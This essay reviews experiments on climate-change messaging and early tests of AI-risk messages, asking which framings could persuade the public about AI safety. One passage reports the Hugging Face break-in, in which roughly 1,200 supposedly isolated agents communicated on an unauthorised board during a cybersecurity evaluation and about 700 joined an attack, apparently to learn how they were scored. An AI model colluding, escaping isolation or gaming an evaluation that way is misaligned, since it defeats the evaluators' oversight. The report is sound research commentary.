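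The disasters did bring some action, but the money went towards the damage and did little about emissions. Within three months of Sandy hitting New York in October 2012, Congress had approved about $50 billion in relief, but it passed no major climate law until 2022. That year, floods in Pakistan killed more than 1,700 people, and in November governments agreed to create a fund for countries damaged by climate change. Poorer countries had wanted such a fund for decades, and Pakistan was leading their negotiating group.

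Fukushima had a more drastic effect in Germany. Within three months of the accident, the government decided to close every German reactor by 2022. Germans had been protesting against nuclear power since the 1970s, and an earlier government had already written a phase-out into law. France had a weaker movement and no such plan, and kept its reactors. This fits Krznaric's account well, but the account is hard to refute because anyone can say after a failure that the movement wasn't strong enough.

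AI may soon provide a harsher test of whether emergencies lead to regulation. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Some forecasters expect such an event to prompt protective rules before anything far worse happens. Governments sometimes act before anyone dies. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. But the Hugging Face break-in, which Sanders and Casar used as their main example, has not yet led to the law they want.

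The panel most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure. If governments respond as they did to Hurricane Sandy, they will spend heavily on protecting power grids and hospitals. That spending would be worthwhile, but it would not limit which AI models companies can train.

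## What do experiments on climate messages show?

A short message about climate change typically moves people's stated opinions by a few points on a 100-point scale. Researchers have had much less success getting people to do anything that takes time or money. They have tested appeals to fear, hope, scientific consensus and future generations many times, but have rarely tested appeals to precaution or planetary boundaries.

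The best evidence comes from megastudies, which randomly assign people to one of many messages, or to none, and then ask everyone the same questions. Most older experiments tested a single message, so if one team got better results with hope than another got with fear, the difference could have come from the message, the audience or the questions.

### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) recruited 59,440 people for the largest megastudy, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They collected ideas from behavioural scientists, chose 11 messages and exercises that had looked promising in earlier research, and gave a control group a passage of literature to read instead.

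The researchers then measured four outcomes. Participants rated their agreement with four statements about climate change (for example, that it poses a serious threat to humanity) and with nine policies, such as higher carbon taxes. They said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do a dull task, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one. For each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

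| Outcome | Most effective message | Difference from control group (94% credible range) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel closer in place, time and social distance | +2.3 points (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Policy support | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6 points (2.0 to 3.2) |
| Sharing | "Doom and gloom" about the consequences | +12.1 points (9.8 to 14.6) |
| Tree planting | None | No increase, and several messages seemed to reduce it |

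The 12.1 for sharing is on a different scale from the much smaller figures for belief and policy support. Sharing was a yes-or-no choice, so its figure measures how many people switched their answer, while the other two are average changes on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief and policy support also had limited room to rise, since they already averaged 85.7 and 72.2.

The team built a web tool that reports results for any subgroup. In these results, the message about scientific consensus raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. But Romania had only 411 participants across 12 conditions, or about 34 in each, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Campaigners should treat such results as hypotheses to test.

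### Believing, supporting, sharing and acting

These outcomes have to be considered separately because the same message can affect them differently. The doom message made people more willing to share climate information, even those who doubted climate change. But it lowered support for climate policy among people whose initial belief ranged from very low to moderate, and participants who saw it planted fewer trees. A campaign that judged its messages by shares would choose this one, and might lose the undecided voters it needed for a carbon tax.

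The four outcomes are positively correlated across participants. In every condition, people who supported more climate policy also planted more trees. But a message that raises policy support won't necessarily get more trees planted.

The tree task is weak evidence that fear stops people from acting. The messages that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some messages still reduced planting, but five others, including the one about scientific consensus, increased it. Half of all participants had also finished all eight pages and couldn't have planted more. In an article for Resilience, members of the team suggest that doom-laden messages lead people to post catastrophic memes and do little else, which is consistent with the sharing result.

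Planting trees is also a poor measure of political action. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) measured actions that a campaign group would ask for. They gave 31,324 Americans one of 17 messages or none, then invited them to sign up for newsletters, sign petitions, write to their representatives and donate.

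In the control group, 65% of people committed to attending climate marches, but only 22% signed up for a newsletter, 19% said they had signed a petition and 16% shared a video. No movement gets close to two-thirds of a country to march, so most of those commitments must be good intentions or politeness. Any experiment that measures only intentions will make a message look more useful than it is.

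Two of the outcomes were real actions that took effort or money. Participants could write letters, which the researchers delivered to the participants' representatives, and could donate to environmental organisations. A message that presented conservation as patriotic increased letter-writing the most, multiplying the odds by 1.27. Since 41% of the control group wrote a letter, that implies roughly 47% with the message. An appeal to keep America's natural treasures pure raised donations by an amount equal to 7% of the maximum gift.

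In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten climate messaging strategies that researchers cite most on 13,544 Americans. Six strategies shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations, a less encouraging result than Goldwert and colleagues found. The journal accepted the study's design before the data were collected, whereas Goldwert and colleagues describe their separate analysis of donations as exploratory, so the negative result probably deserves more weight. Six extra letters for every hundred people would still be useful to a campaign.

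### Do frightening messages backfire?

Many climate communicators believe that dire warnings make people deny the problem. The best-known support for this idea is Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), which argued that dire forecasts threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by dismissing global warming.

The evidence was thin. The first experiment used 97 Berkeley undergraduates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, the second had 45 online participants, who unscrambled sentences that primed some of them to see the world as just.

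The finding was also narrower than its reputation suggests. Dire messages without a solution increased scepticism only among people who believed strongly in a just world, and dire messages with a solution reduced scepticism among those same people. Willer, Abeles and colleagues, including Feinberg, restated the result this way in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), a plan to replicate the work. They called the original studies underpowered, meaning too small to detect such an effect reliably, and proposed replications with 6,860 people. The plan contains no results.

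Later large experiments have not confirmed the claim. Both men worked with Voelkel and colleagues on five replications of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that the strategies persuade. This result is more a reason to distrust famous findings in general than evidence against this one. In the 63-country study, the doom message did not lower average belief in climate change. It could still have lowered belief among people who strongly believe in a just world, so the narrow claim remains unconfirmed. There is little evidence for the broad claim that frightening messages make the public stop believing in climate change.

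The worry about policy is better supported. The researchers found the drop in policy support among less convinced people in a very large sample, but they had to estimate what participants believed beforehand because they hadn't asked.

Fear can also be useful. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 exercises on 7,624 American adults. The exercise that best motivated action had people imagine and write about living through a bad future that the world could have prevented. It increased their fear, anger and sense of risk, and their intentions to do things like drive less, donate and volunteer. Imagining a good future that climate action had brought about did not reliably raise those intentions.

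This exercise made the harm personal and preventable, which may explain why it worked better than a message of doom alone. But the two studies also measured different outcomes, and Sinclair and colleagues measured intentions, which people often don't act on, as the numbers on marches show. Critics objected that the exercises might work only on people who already accept climate change. Sinclair (2025) reported in *Reply to Loh and Ren* that follow-up studies had reproduced some of the effects in nationally representative samples that included deniers, with no sign of backfire.

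### Hope and the belief that action works

Erik Hoel wanted AI safety advocates to copy the panic of climate activism, while *Second Thoughts* recommended copying its hopeful messages. The experiments show no clear advantage for hope either. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023) combined 46 studies and found that messages designed to inspire hope increased engagement with climate change by 0.08 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who saw a hopeful message would be more engaged than about 53% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

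What people are hopeful about matters more. Those who felt hopeful about taking action themselves tended to be more engaged (a correlation of 0.40), while those whose hope rested on climate change not being a problem tended to be less engaged (−0.40). These are correlations, so being engaged may make people more hopeful about acting, rather than the other way around.

The most consistently effective message in the study by Goldwert and colleagues fits this pattern. It described successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's push for the Inflation Reduction Act, and said that taking part would make participants happier and connect them with other people. Participants then wrote about their own experiences. The message raised public advocacy, such as newsletter sign-ups and commitments to march, by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6. Follow-up studies suggested that it worked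 mainly by strengthening people's belief that collective action gets results, although the emotional part was also needed.

Reassuring people that society can solve climate change seems to be much less persuasive than giving an example of people winning something, though none of these studies compared the two directly. *Hopium or empowering hope?* put the effect of that reassurance at 0.05 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

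### Telling people that scientists agree

The consensus message, usually that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, is among the most studied in climate communication. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested it on 10,527 people. On average, these people had underestimated the agreement by 12 percentage points.

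The message corrected this mistake well. It raised people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, which put the average reader above about 68% of the control group. It had much weaker effects on their own beliefs about climate change (0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations) and on their worry (about 0.05), and it did not directly increase support for public action.

Većkalov and colleagues also tested a version that added that 88% of climate experts regard climate change as a crisis. It did no better than the original, even at making people think of climate change as a crisis. This is one of the few direct tests of emergency language, and it suggests that campaigners gain little by adding the word "crisis" to a message about science.

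Among Americans, the consensus message does somewhat better than other messages. Of the ten strategies Voelkel and colleagues tested, it had the strongest effect on the belief that the world has warmed, according to Reinhart and Pobis's *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (2026). The most successful version also warned readers about fake debates that cast doubt on the consensus, according to ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages*.

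Such warnings, which researchers call inoculation, have a mixed record. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested six kinds on 6,816 people and found no evidence that any of them raised belief in climate change. Exposure to real disinformation, however, strongly reduced that belief.

Telling people that scientists agree can also change beliefs about a technology's safety. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* tested such messages on both climate change and the safety of genetically modified food, and on both subjects linked changes in perceived agreement to changes in people's own beliefs. The indirect shift in climate beliefs was 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. The consensus on modified food was that it is safe, so AI companies could use the same technique if experts ever agree that their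 models are harmless.

### Letters to a child

The letter exercise comes closest to testing appeals to future generations. Participants write a letter to a child they are close to, for the child to read as an adult, describing what they have done and hope to do to leave a habitable planet.

In the 63-country study, this message was the best for policy support and the only one that worked at nearly every level of initial belief. Sinclair and colleagues found it a close second to the imagined bad future for motivating action, and among the best for getting people to share petitions. It made people angrier, but also more hopeful and determined.

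Goldwert and colleagues included this message as a benchmark because of this record, but other messages outperformed it. Its apparent effect on public advocacy was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Among Democrats, however, it increased financial advocacy more than any other message, by 7 percentage points.

We can learn little about intergenerational justice from these results. The letter's recipient is alive and the writer already loves her, so the disputes about unborn people don't arise. Writing the letter also makes people list their own efforts, and they may support climate policy afterwards partly to be consistent with what they wrote. So the results are better evidence for talking about particular living children than for talking about the people of 2200.

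### Different messages for different voters

In the study by Voelkel and colleagues, the effects of climate messages varied little by party, even when researchers had designed a message for one side. Campaigners often assume instead that conservatives need their own moral language, built on loyalty, authority and purity. In Goldwert and colleagues' study, the purity message produced the largest rise in financial advocacy among Republicans, 7 percentage points, while most other messages had limited effects on them. But the purity message also worked on the sample as a whole.

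A preregistered replication, *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, found that these messages did not narrow the gap between conservatives and others. One explanation is that communicators guess wrongly about what conservatives value. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, tested messages tailored to participants' actual top moral values and concluded that moral reframing works when communicators don't make incorrect assumptions. Communicators would therefore need to ask people what they care about, which they can't do through a medium like a billboard.

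### How far to trust the published effects

Megastudies find smaller effects than the older literature might suggest. *Systematic review raises doubts about the effectiveness of framing in climate change* (Bernauer, Wicki and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 121 experiments on climate and environmental framing. The vast majority reported significant effects, but few of the researchers had published their data, so outsiders couldn't check most of the results. Bernauer and colleagues also surveyed framing researchers, whose answers suggested that null results were usually published only alongside positive ones. They then reanalysed studies that claimed different effects on supporters of different political parties, and found that many of the differences were fragile.

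*Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, a meta-analysis by Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), found that messages improved climate attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations on average across 76 American experiments with 76,033 participants. Even this small effect may be too large if journals mostly publish successful experiments. The kind of message made no significant difference. Messages shifted belief more than policy support, and those that promoted scepticism had stronger effects than those that promoted belief.

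That last result puts anyone who warns about a danger at a disadvantage, because opponents need less effort to create doubt than campaigners need to create concern. A well-framed message may gain a point or two over a mediocre one, but a rebuttal could cancel the whole effect.

### One survey and years of campaigning

An online experiment can overstate what a message would do in public. Participants are paid to read the message, usually hear no reply from the other side, and answer questions within minutes. Most people who come across a campaign scroll past it, and those who stop may soon hear a rebuttal.

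An experiment that tests a single message can understate the effect of a campaign, because campaigns repeat their messages. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, found that claims seemed truer to people when repeated. But repetition helped sceptical claims about as much as scientific ones, even among people who accepted climate science. Years of campaigning may therefore achieve far more than a single message, or years of opposition may cancel out the effect.

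Researchers know very little about how long the effects last. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, but only 25% responded, too few to detect lasting changes. *Hopium or empowering hope?* covers 24 experiments on hope, only three of which measured engagement at any later time. Jan Voelkel compares a short message to a session of physical therapy, which points to what would have to change but doesn't cure the patient.

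Campaigns also recruit organisers, give journalists stories and make politicians fear for their seats, none of which a survey can imitate. Extinction Rebellion's disruptions put the phrase "climate emergency" into Parliament without first winning over the average voter. Protest may have most of its effect by raising the salience of an issue, but an experiment that asks people about climate change can't show whether a framing would have made them think of it unprompted.

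Danielle Goldwert and Madalina Vlasceanu think the main obstacle ahead is moving from controlled experiments to real life, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). Real campaigns usually mix several framings, while the experiments separate them. Even if a message gets more people to act, someone still has to find out when their action changes policy. Voelkel's team plans field experiments. Willer, who helped lead the team, says he is quite open to finding that psychological techniques don't help change opinion on climate change.

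### The framings nobody has tested

The table matches the experiments to the framings that AI safety advocates might borrow.

| Framing | Closest test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Doom message; imagining oneself in a preventable bad future | More sharing but lower policy support among the less convinced; stronger intentions to act |
| Emergency | Adding "crisis" to the consensus message | No extra effect |
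| Scientific consensus | The 97% message | Large effect on perceived agreement, small effect on belief |
| Future generations | Letter to a child | Small rise in policy support, stronger intentions to act |
| Precaution | No direct test | Unknown |
| Planetary boundaries | No direct test | Unknown |

Vlasceanu, Goldwert, Sinclair and their colleagues tested a total of 45 messages and exercises, some of which overlapped. None of these argued that people should act before the evidence is complete, put the burden of proof on polluters, or described a measured limit that humanity has crossed. None of the researchers gave people a deadline like the 12-year one from 2018 and then tested them again after it had passed.

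The consensus message persuades people by removing doubt, whereas the precautionary principle is meant for cases in which doubt remains. The message's success therefore doesn't support the argument "we don't know, so we should stop".

Researchers could test the precaution framing fairly easily. They could describe a new chemical to everyone in the same words, tell half that the company must show it is safe and the other half that the government must show it is dangerous, then ask both groups whether the company should be allowed to sell it. To test the boundary framing, they could present the same rise in carbon dioxide either as a crossed limit or as a steadily growing risk. They could survey people again a year later to see whether those who had heard about the limit trusted scientists less because nothing dramatic had happened. Until someone runs such experiments, claims that these two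 framings persuade or alienate the public are guesses.

### What could carry over to AI

The gap between agreeing and acting is the finding most likely to hold for AI. It appears in several studies that used different messages and measures, and it depends more on how demanding the action is than on the subject. People who say in a survey that they support regulating AI have no more reason to give up an evening for that cause than people who say they support cutting carbon emissions.

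Messages may move opinions further on AI than on climate. Većkalov and colleagues found that the consensus message worked better on people who were less familiar with it and whose beliefs needed more correcting. Most participants in the climate experiments had heard about climate change for decades, and their average belief was already close to the top of the scale. Fewer people have a settled view of whether AI could escape human control. But opinions that are easy to shift are also easy for opponents to shift back, and in the climate studies, messages that cast doubt were more effective.

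The appeal to collective power could also work for AI safety, since people want to know that their effort will achieve something, whatever the issue. But advocates need victories to cite. Climate campaigners could cite a law that committed hundreds of billions of dollars, while AI safety advocates can cite SB 53, a transparency law, but have not won a pause. A message that exaggerated their wins would be easy to expose.

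The letter to a child would only partly carry over to AI. Parents worry about how both AI and climate change will affect their children's future, but the exercise asks people to describe their own efforts, and most have no AI equivalent of driving less or eating less meat. At most, they might have written to a legislator. An AI version would probably have to describe what the writer wants governments to do, and it might not work as well.

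Frightening messages about AI will probably spread, because bad news attracts attention on most subjects. If they also put off people who doubt the danger, as the doom message did with climate policy, they would do more damage when fewer people accept the risk. The effects of purity and consensus messages depend more on their content. The purity message was about national parks, and AI researchers have no 97% agreement to report.

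Experts' intuition about messages is a poor substitute for testing them. In an experiment linked to the 63-country study, academics predicted the messages' effects on belief and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on behaviour.

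## What do tests of AI risk messages show?

Researchers have tested far fewer messages about AI than about climate change. When people have to choose between messages about AI, they tend to pick ones about jobs and children and reject ones about extinction. But people who read headlines about extinction are more convinced afterward that AI could cause it than people who read none. Both results can be right, because a message can persuade people who wouldn't pick it.

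### Jobs and children first, extinction last

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). It tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and the least compelling reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

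Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons came in the middle, and people more often rejected messages on the other three themes, existential risk most of all. A message's theme mattered more than its style. Messages about jobs and children did best when they simply described the risk, and worse when they told a story or appealed to what experts or other people think.

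Three messages are a small sample for judging a theme. One message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. People picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Better-written messages on existential risk might also have done better.

Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

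The researchers are campaigners. Two work for Seismic, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They had argued that extinction messages fail before they presented a test that supported this view. I doubt this biased them against AI safety, since they want governments to regulate catastrophic risks and are arguing about how to achieve that. But they chose the themes, wrote the messages and picked a method that cannot show whether any message changed anyone's mind.

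### Choosing a message and being persuaded by it

The method is called maximum difference scaling, or best-worst choice. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. Scores run from 1 (always best) to −1 (always worst).

The table gives the invented chance that each of two hypothetical people, Ann and Ben, would sign a petition after reading no message or only one of four messages.

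| | No message | Jobs | Children | Weapons | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70% | 80% | 78% | 76% | 75% |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 5% |

Suppose Ann and Ben both choose the jobs message as best and the extinction message as worst, so jobs scores 1, extinction scores −1 and the other two messages score 0. All four messages make Ann more likely to sign, but none of them makes Ben more likely to. A campaign could not tell this from the scores alone.

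People who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks, while best-worst choice forces them to pick the strongest and weakest. That suits an organisation that has already decided to run an advertisement and needs to choose between drafts. But some theme has to come last even if every message works, and without a control group nobody can tell how many of these people would have signed anyway.

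An early test by the research group AI Impacts shows that people can find an argument compelling without being persuaded by it. In 2024 it polled about 570 Americans over four rounds. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and estimated the chance again. One argument was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

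The arguments themselves had little overall effect. Of about 500 people in the main round, 20% raised their estimate of the risk, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it. The difference, about 25 people, could be due to chance. In the first round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. The appeal to expert opinion performed worst, possibly because it included experts' estimate of around 5%. The average participant had started at 24%, so deferring to the experts would have meant lowering their estimate.

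AI Impacts ran the polls informally and did not analyse them carefully. Still, the result for expert opinion is a reason to be cautious about copying the climate consensus message.

### What randomised experiments found

The largest experiments on extinction messages are more encouraging. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

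The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are 6 or 7% of the scale's range, a larger effect than most climate messages have. But the third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was only about 3% of the range and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. People had also just read that AI could do this, so their increased agreement a minute later is a modest result.

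Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as *Nature*'s editors feared in 2023. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

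That is reassuring for a movement split between the two concerns, but it only partly answers the complaint. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects there without changing anyone's ratings.

The jobs theme, which did best in Seismic's test, has also been tested in a proper experiment. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They showed three groups an invented politician's statement on AI and automation, while a fourth group saw none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers.

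In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that by 6.7 percentage points, a large effect for a few paragraphs of text. It had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. I calculate from the group sizes that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 3.6 points on that question, so it might have missed a smaller gain.

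The gap between intention and action was as wide as in the climate experiments. Around 43% of people said they would sign one of the petitions offered, and about 3% did. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer affected what they wanted from politicians.

So a message about jobs can win agreement without getting people to act. In Seismic's own focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain, which may explain why.

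Battiston and colleagues found that an optimistic statement about AI cut willingness to sign by 3 points, and one that balanced gains against losses cut it by 3.5 points. They conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. That holds for these two statements, but their results don't show that warnings have the same effect.

### Does an earlier date raise alarm?

At least one experiment has tested whether people are more alarmed about AI when told it will arrive sooner. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, in March 2024 the researchers Menon and Zhang told different groups that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. People who heard 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than people who heard 2060.

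This suggests that shorter timelines may not create urgency by themselves. Menon thinks Americans' beliefs about automation are hard to change. People may also not have believed the date, since a claim that AI would threaten their job within two years may have sounded like hype in early 2024. The experiment was about work, and a date for extinction might have a different effect, but nobody seems to have tested one.

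### Reassuring messages

So far, the evidence on AI doesn't show the advantage that doubt had in the climate experiments. Battiston and colleagues' optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points, less than half as much as their pessimistic statement raised it.

Good news about AI can still weaken support for regulating it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested positive and negative descriptions of AI's effect on the environment on 2,142 Americans. The positive descriptions lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. None of these researchers tested the rebuttals that AI safety advocates are most likely to face, such as that extinction is science fiction or that China will not stop.

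### From company leaders' warnings to the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested something closer to that problem. It ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to record their moment-to-moment reactions as they listen to a script, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds.

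In late July, the script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of.

METR investigated the break-in and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board during the cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation calculated their scores.

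Engagious described the story's persuasive effect as sizable. Participants who had dismissed catastrophic risk as fearmongering now found it plausible, and many were horrified.

I would trust the direction of this result more than its size. The summary doesn't include scores or the number of participants. Between rounds, Engagious also added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, which gave people a familiar reference point, and replaced a weak claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the break-in alone.

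The result helps to choose between explanations of why extinction messages do badly. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with dangers they haven't experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for any of these in the case of AI. A real incident made people listen, which fits the third explanation better than the first, because if fear of death were the main obstacle, the incident should have made them more defensive. The third explanation also fits their account of *The Day After*, the 1983 film about nuclear war, which they think moved the public partly because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

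The break-in has limits as a campaign story. The agents broke in to get information about a test, so a speaker who says they turned on humanity can expect to be corrected. The story was also new to nearly everyone in August, and it may have less effect on an audience that has already heard it and seen nothing worse follow.

Conservatives had doubts about regulation as well as about the danger. They accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general, and some of the men worried that the United States would bind itself while China did not. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side, and participants believed little of what it promised about health, food and the economy.

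### Starting with present harms

Engagious recommends a speech that begins with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then discusses the break-in, and finally raises catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues also want campaigners to begin with harms people already recognise. They hope that rules written for those harms, such as safety testing before release and independent audits, will also help against the worst ones.

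They draw their precedent from environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into one agenda. They offer this as a way to think about the problem and don't predict that AI will follow the same course. They also admit that a campaign about chatbots and children could end with age limits and parental controls.

The dial tests partly support the hopeful version. In the first round, participants backed all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These policies included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch". Advocates who want them may not need to persuade anyone about extinction. But the six policies did not include a halt to superintelligence, and someone who fears only for their job or their children's schooling seems to have little reason to support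 one.

### Testing people before and after

Some advocates measure persuasion by surveying the same people before and after an event. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. He then spoke for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before taking questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience themselves and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

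Among the 89 people whose two answers could be matched, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose by about 6 points, to 56.9%, and 54 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the medians are midpoints of those ranges. The median is the 45th answer in order, so a few people moving up one range can raise it by 20 points.

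The bigger problem is that the audience was unrepresentative. About 180 people came to an evening talk about a book with that title, and 93% of the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll that used the same sentence. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. To answer the question, people also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which makes a high answer more natural.

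Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. These groups are tiny, but the results fit the climate finding that a message has the most effect on people who haven't heard it before.

Asking people only afterwards whether they have changed their minds provides even weaker evidence. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of readers said that a three-minute explainer on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk, but the question is almost a leading one. When AI Impacts asked people for an estimate before and after, only one in five raised their estimate.

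### Making a distant risk feel personal

If lack of personal experience is the obstacle, a campaign could try to supply some. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own life after some event. It asks about their circumstances, drafts an opening and suggests the next few words as they type. The researchers tested it with stories about cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and a cyberattack against satellites (894 people), but not about AI risk.

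Writing the story made both risks feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Compared with people who wrote about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity, those who wrote the satellite story became much more supportive of protective policies (0.67 standard deviations), while those who wrote the science story barely changed (0.10, not significant).

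Loss of control over AI probably resembles the satellite attack more, because it is unfamiliar and most people have not yet taken a side. But Ashkinaze and colleagues measured policy views with two questions in the first experiment and seven in the second, which may explain some of the difference in results. A day without satellite navigation is also easy to imagine. A story about losing control of AI has to explain how it happens, and if it ends in extinction, there is no life afterward to describe. An AI version would probably work better with a smaller disaster, such as a hospital whose systems stop responding to instructions.

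### Believing in extinction and caring about it

More voters agree with AI safety advocates about extinction risk than treat AI as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

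A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, while about 2% thought extinction likely and did rank it there. Surprisingly, this means that only around 7% of voters who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with around 5% of everyone else, and that difference may be due to rounding. Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have almost no effect on whether people treat it as a priority.

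Some respondents may say "likely" without meaning it, as people do when they promise to join a march. Others may mean it but think politicians can do nothing about it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, an analyst at The Argument, fears that only a crisis will make voters care.

Later polls found more alarm, but they asked different questions. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, and 85% named the economy.

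| Question | Poll in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | May–June | 27% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | September | About 67% |
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | September | 73% |
| AI is one of my top two issues | May–June | 6% |
| AI is among the most important issues for my vote | October | 35% |

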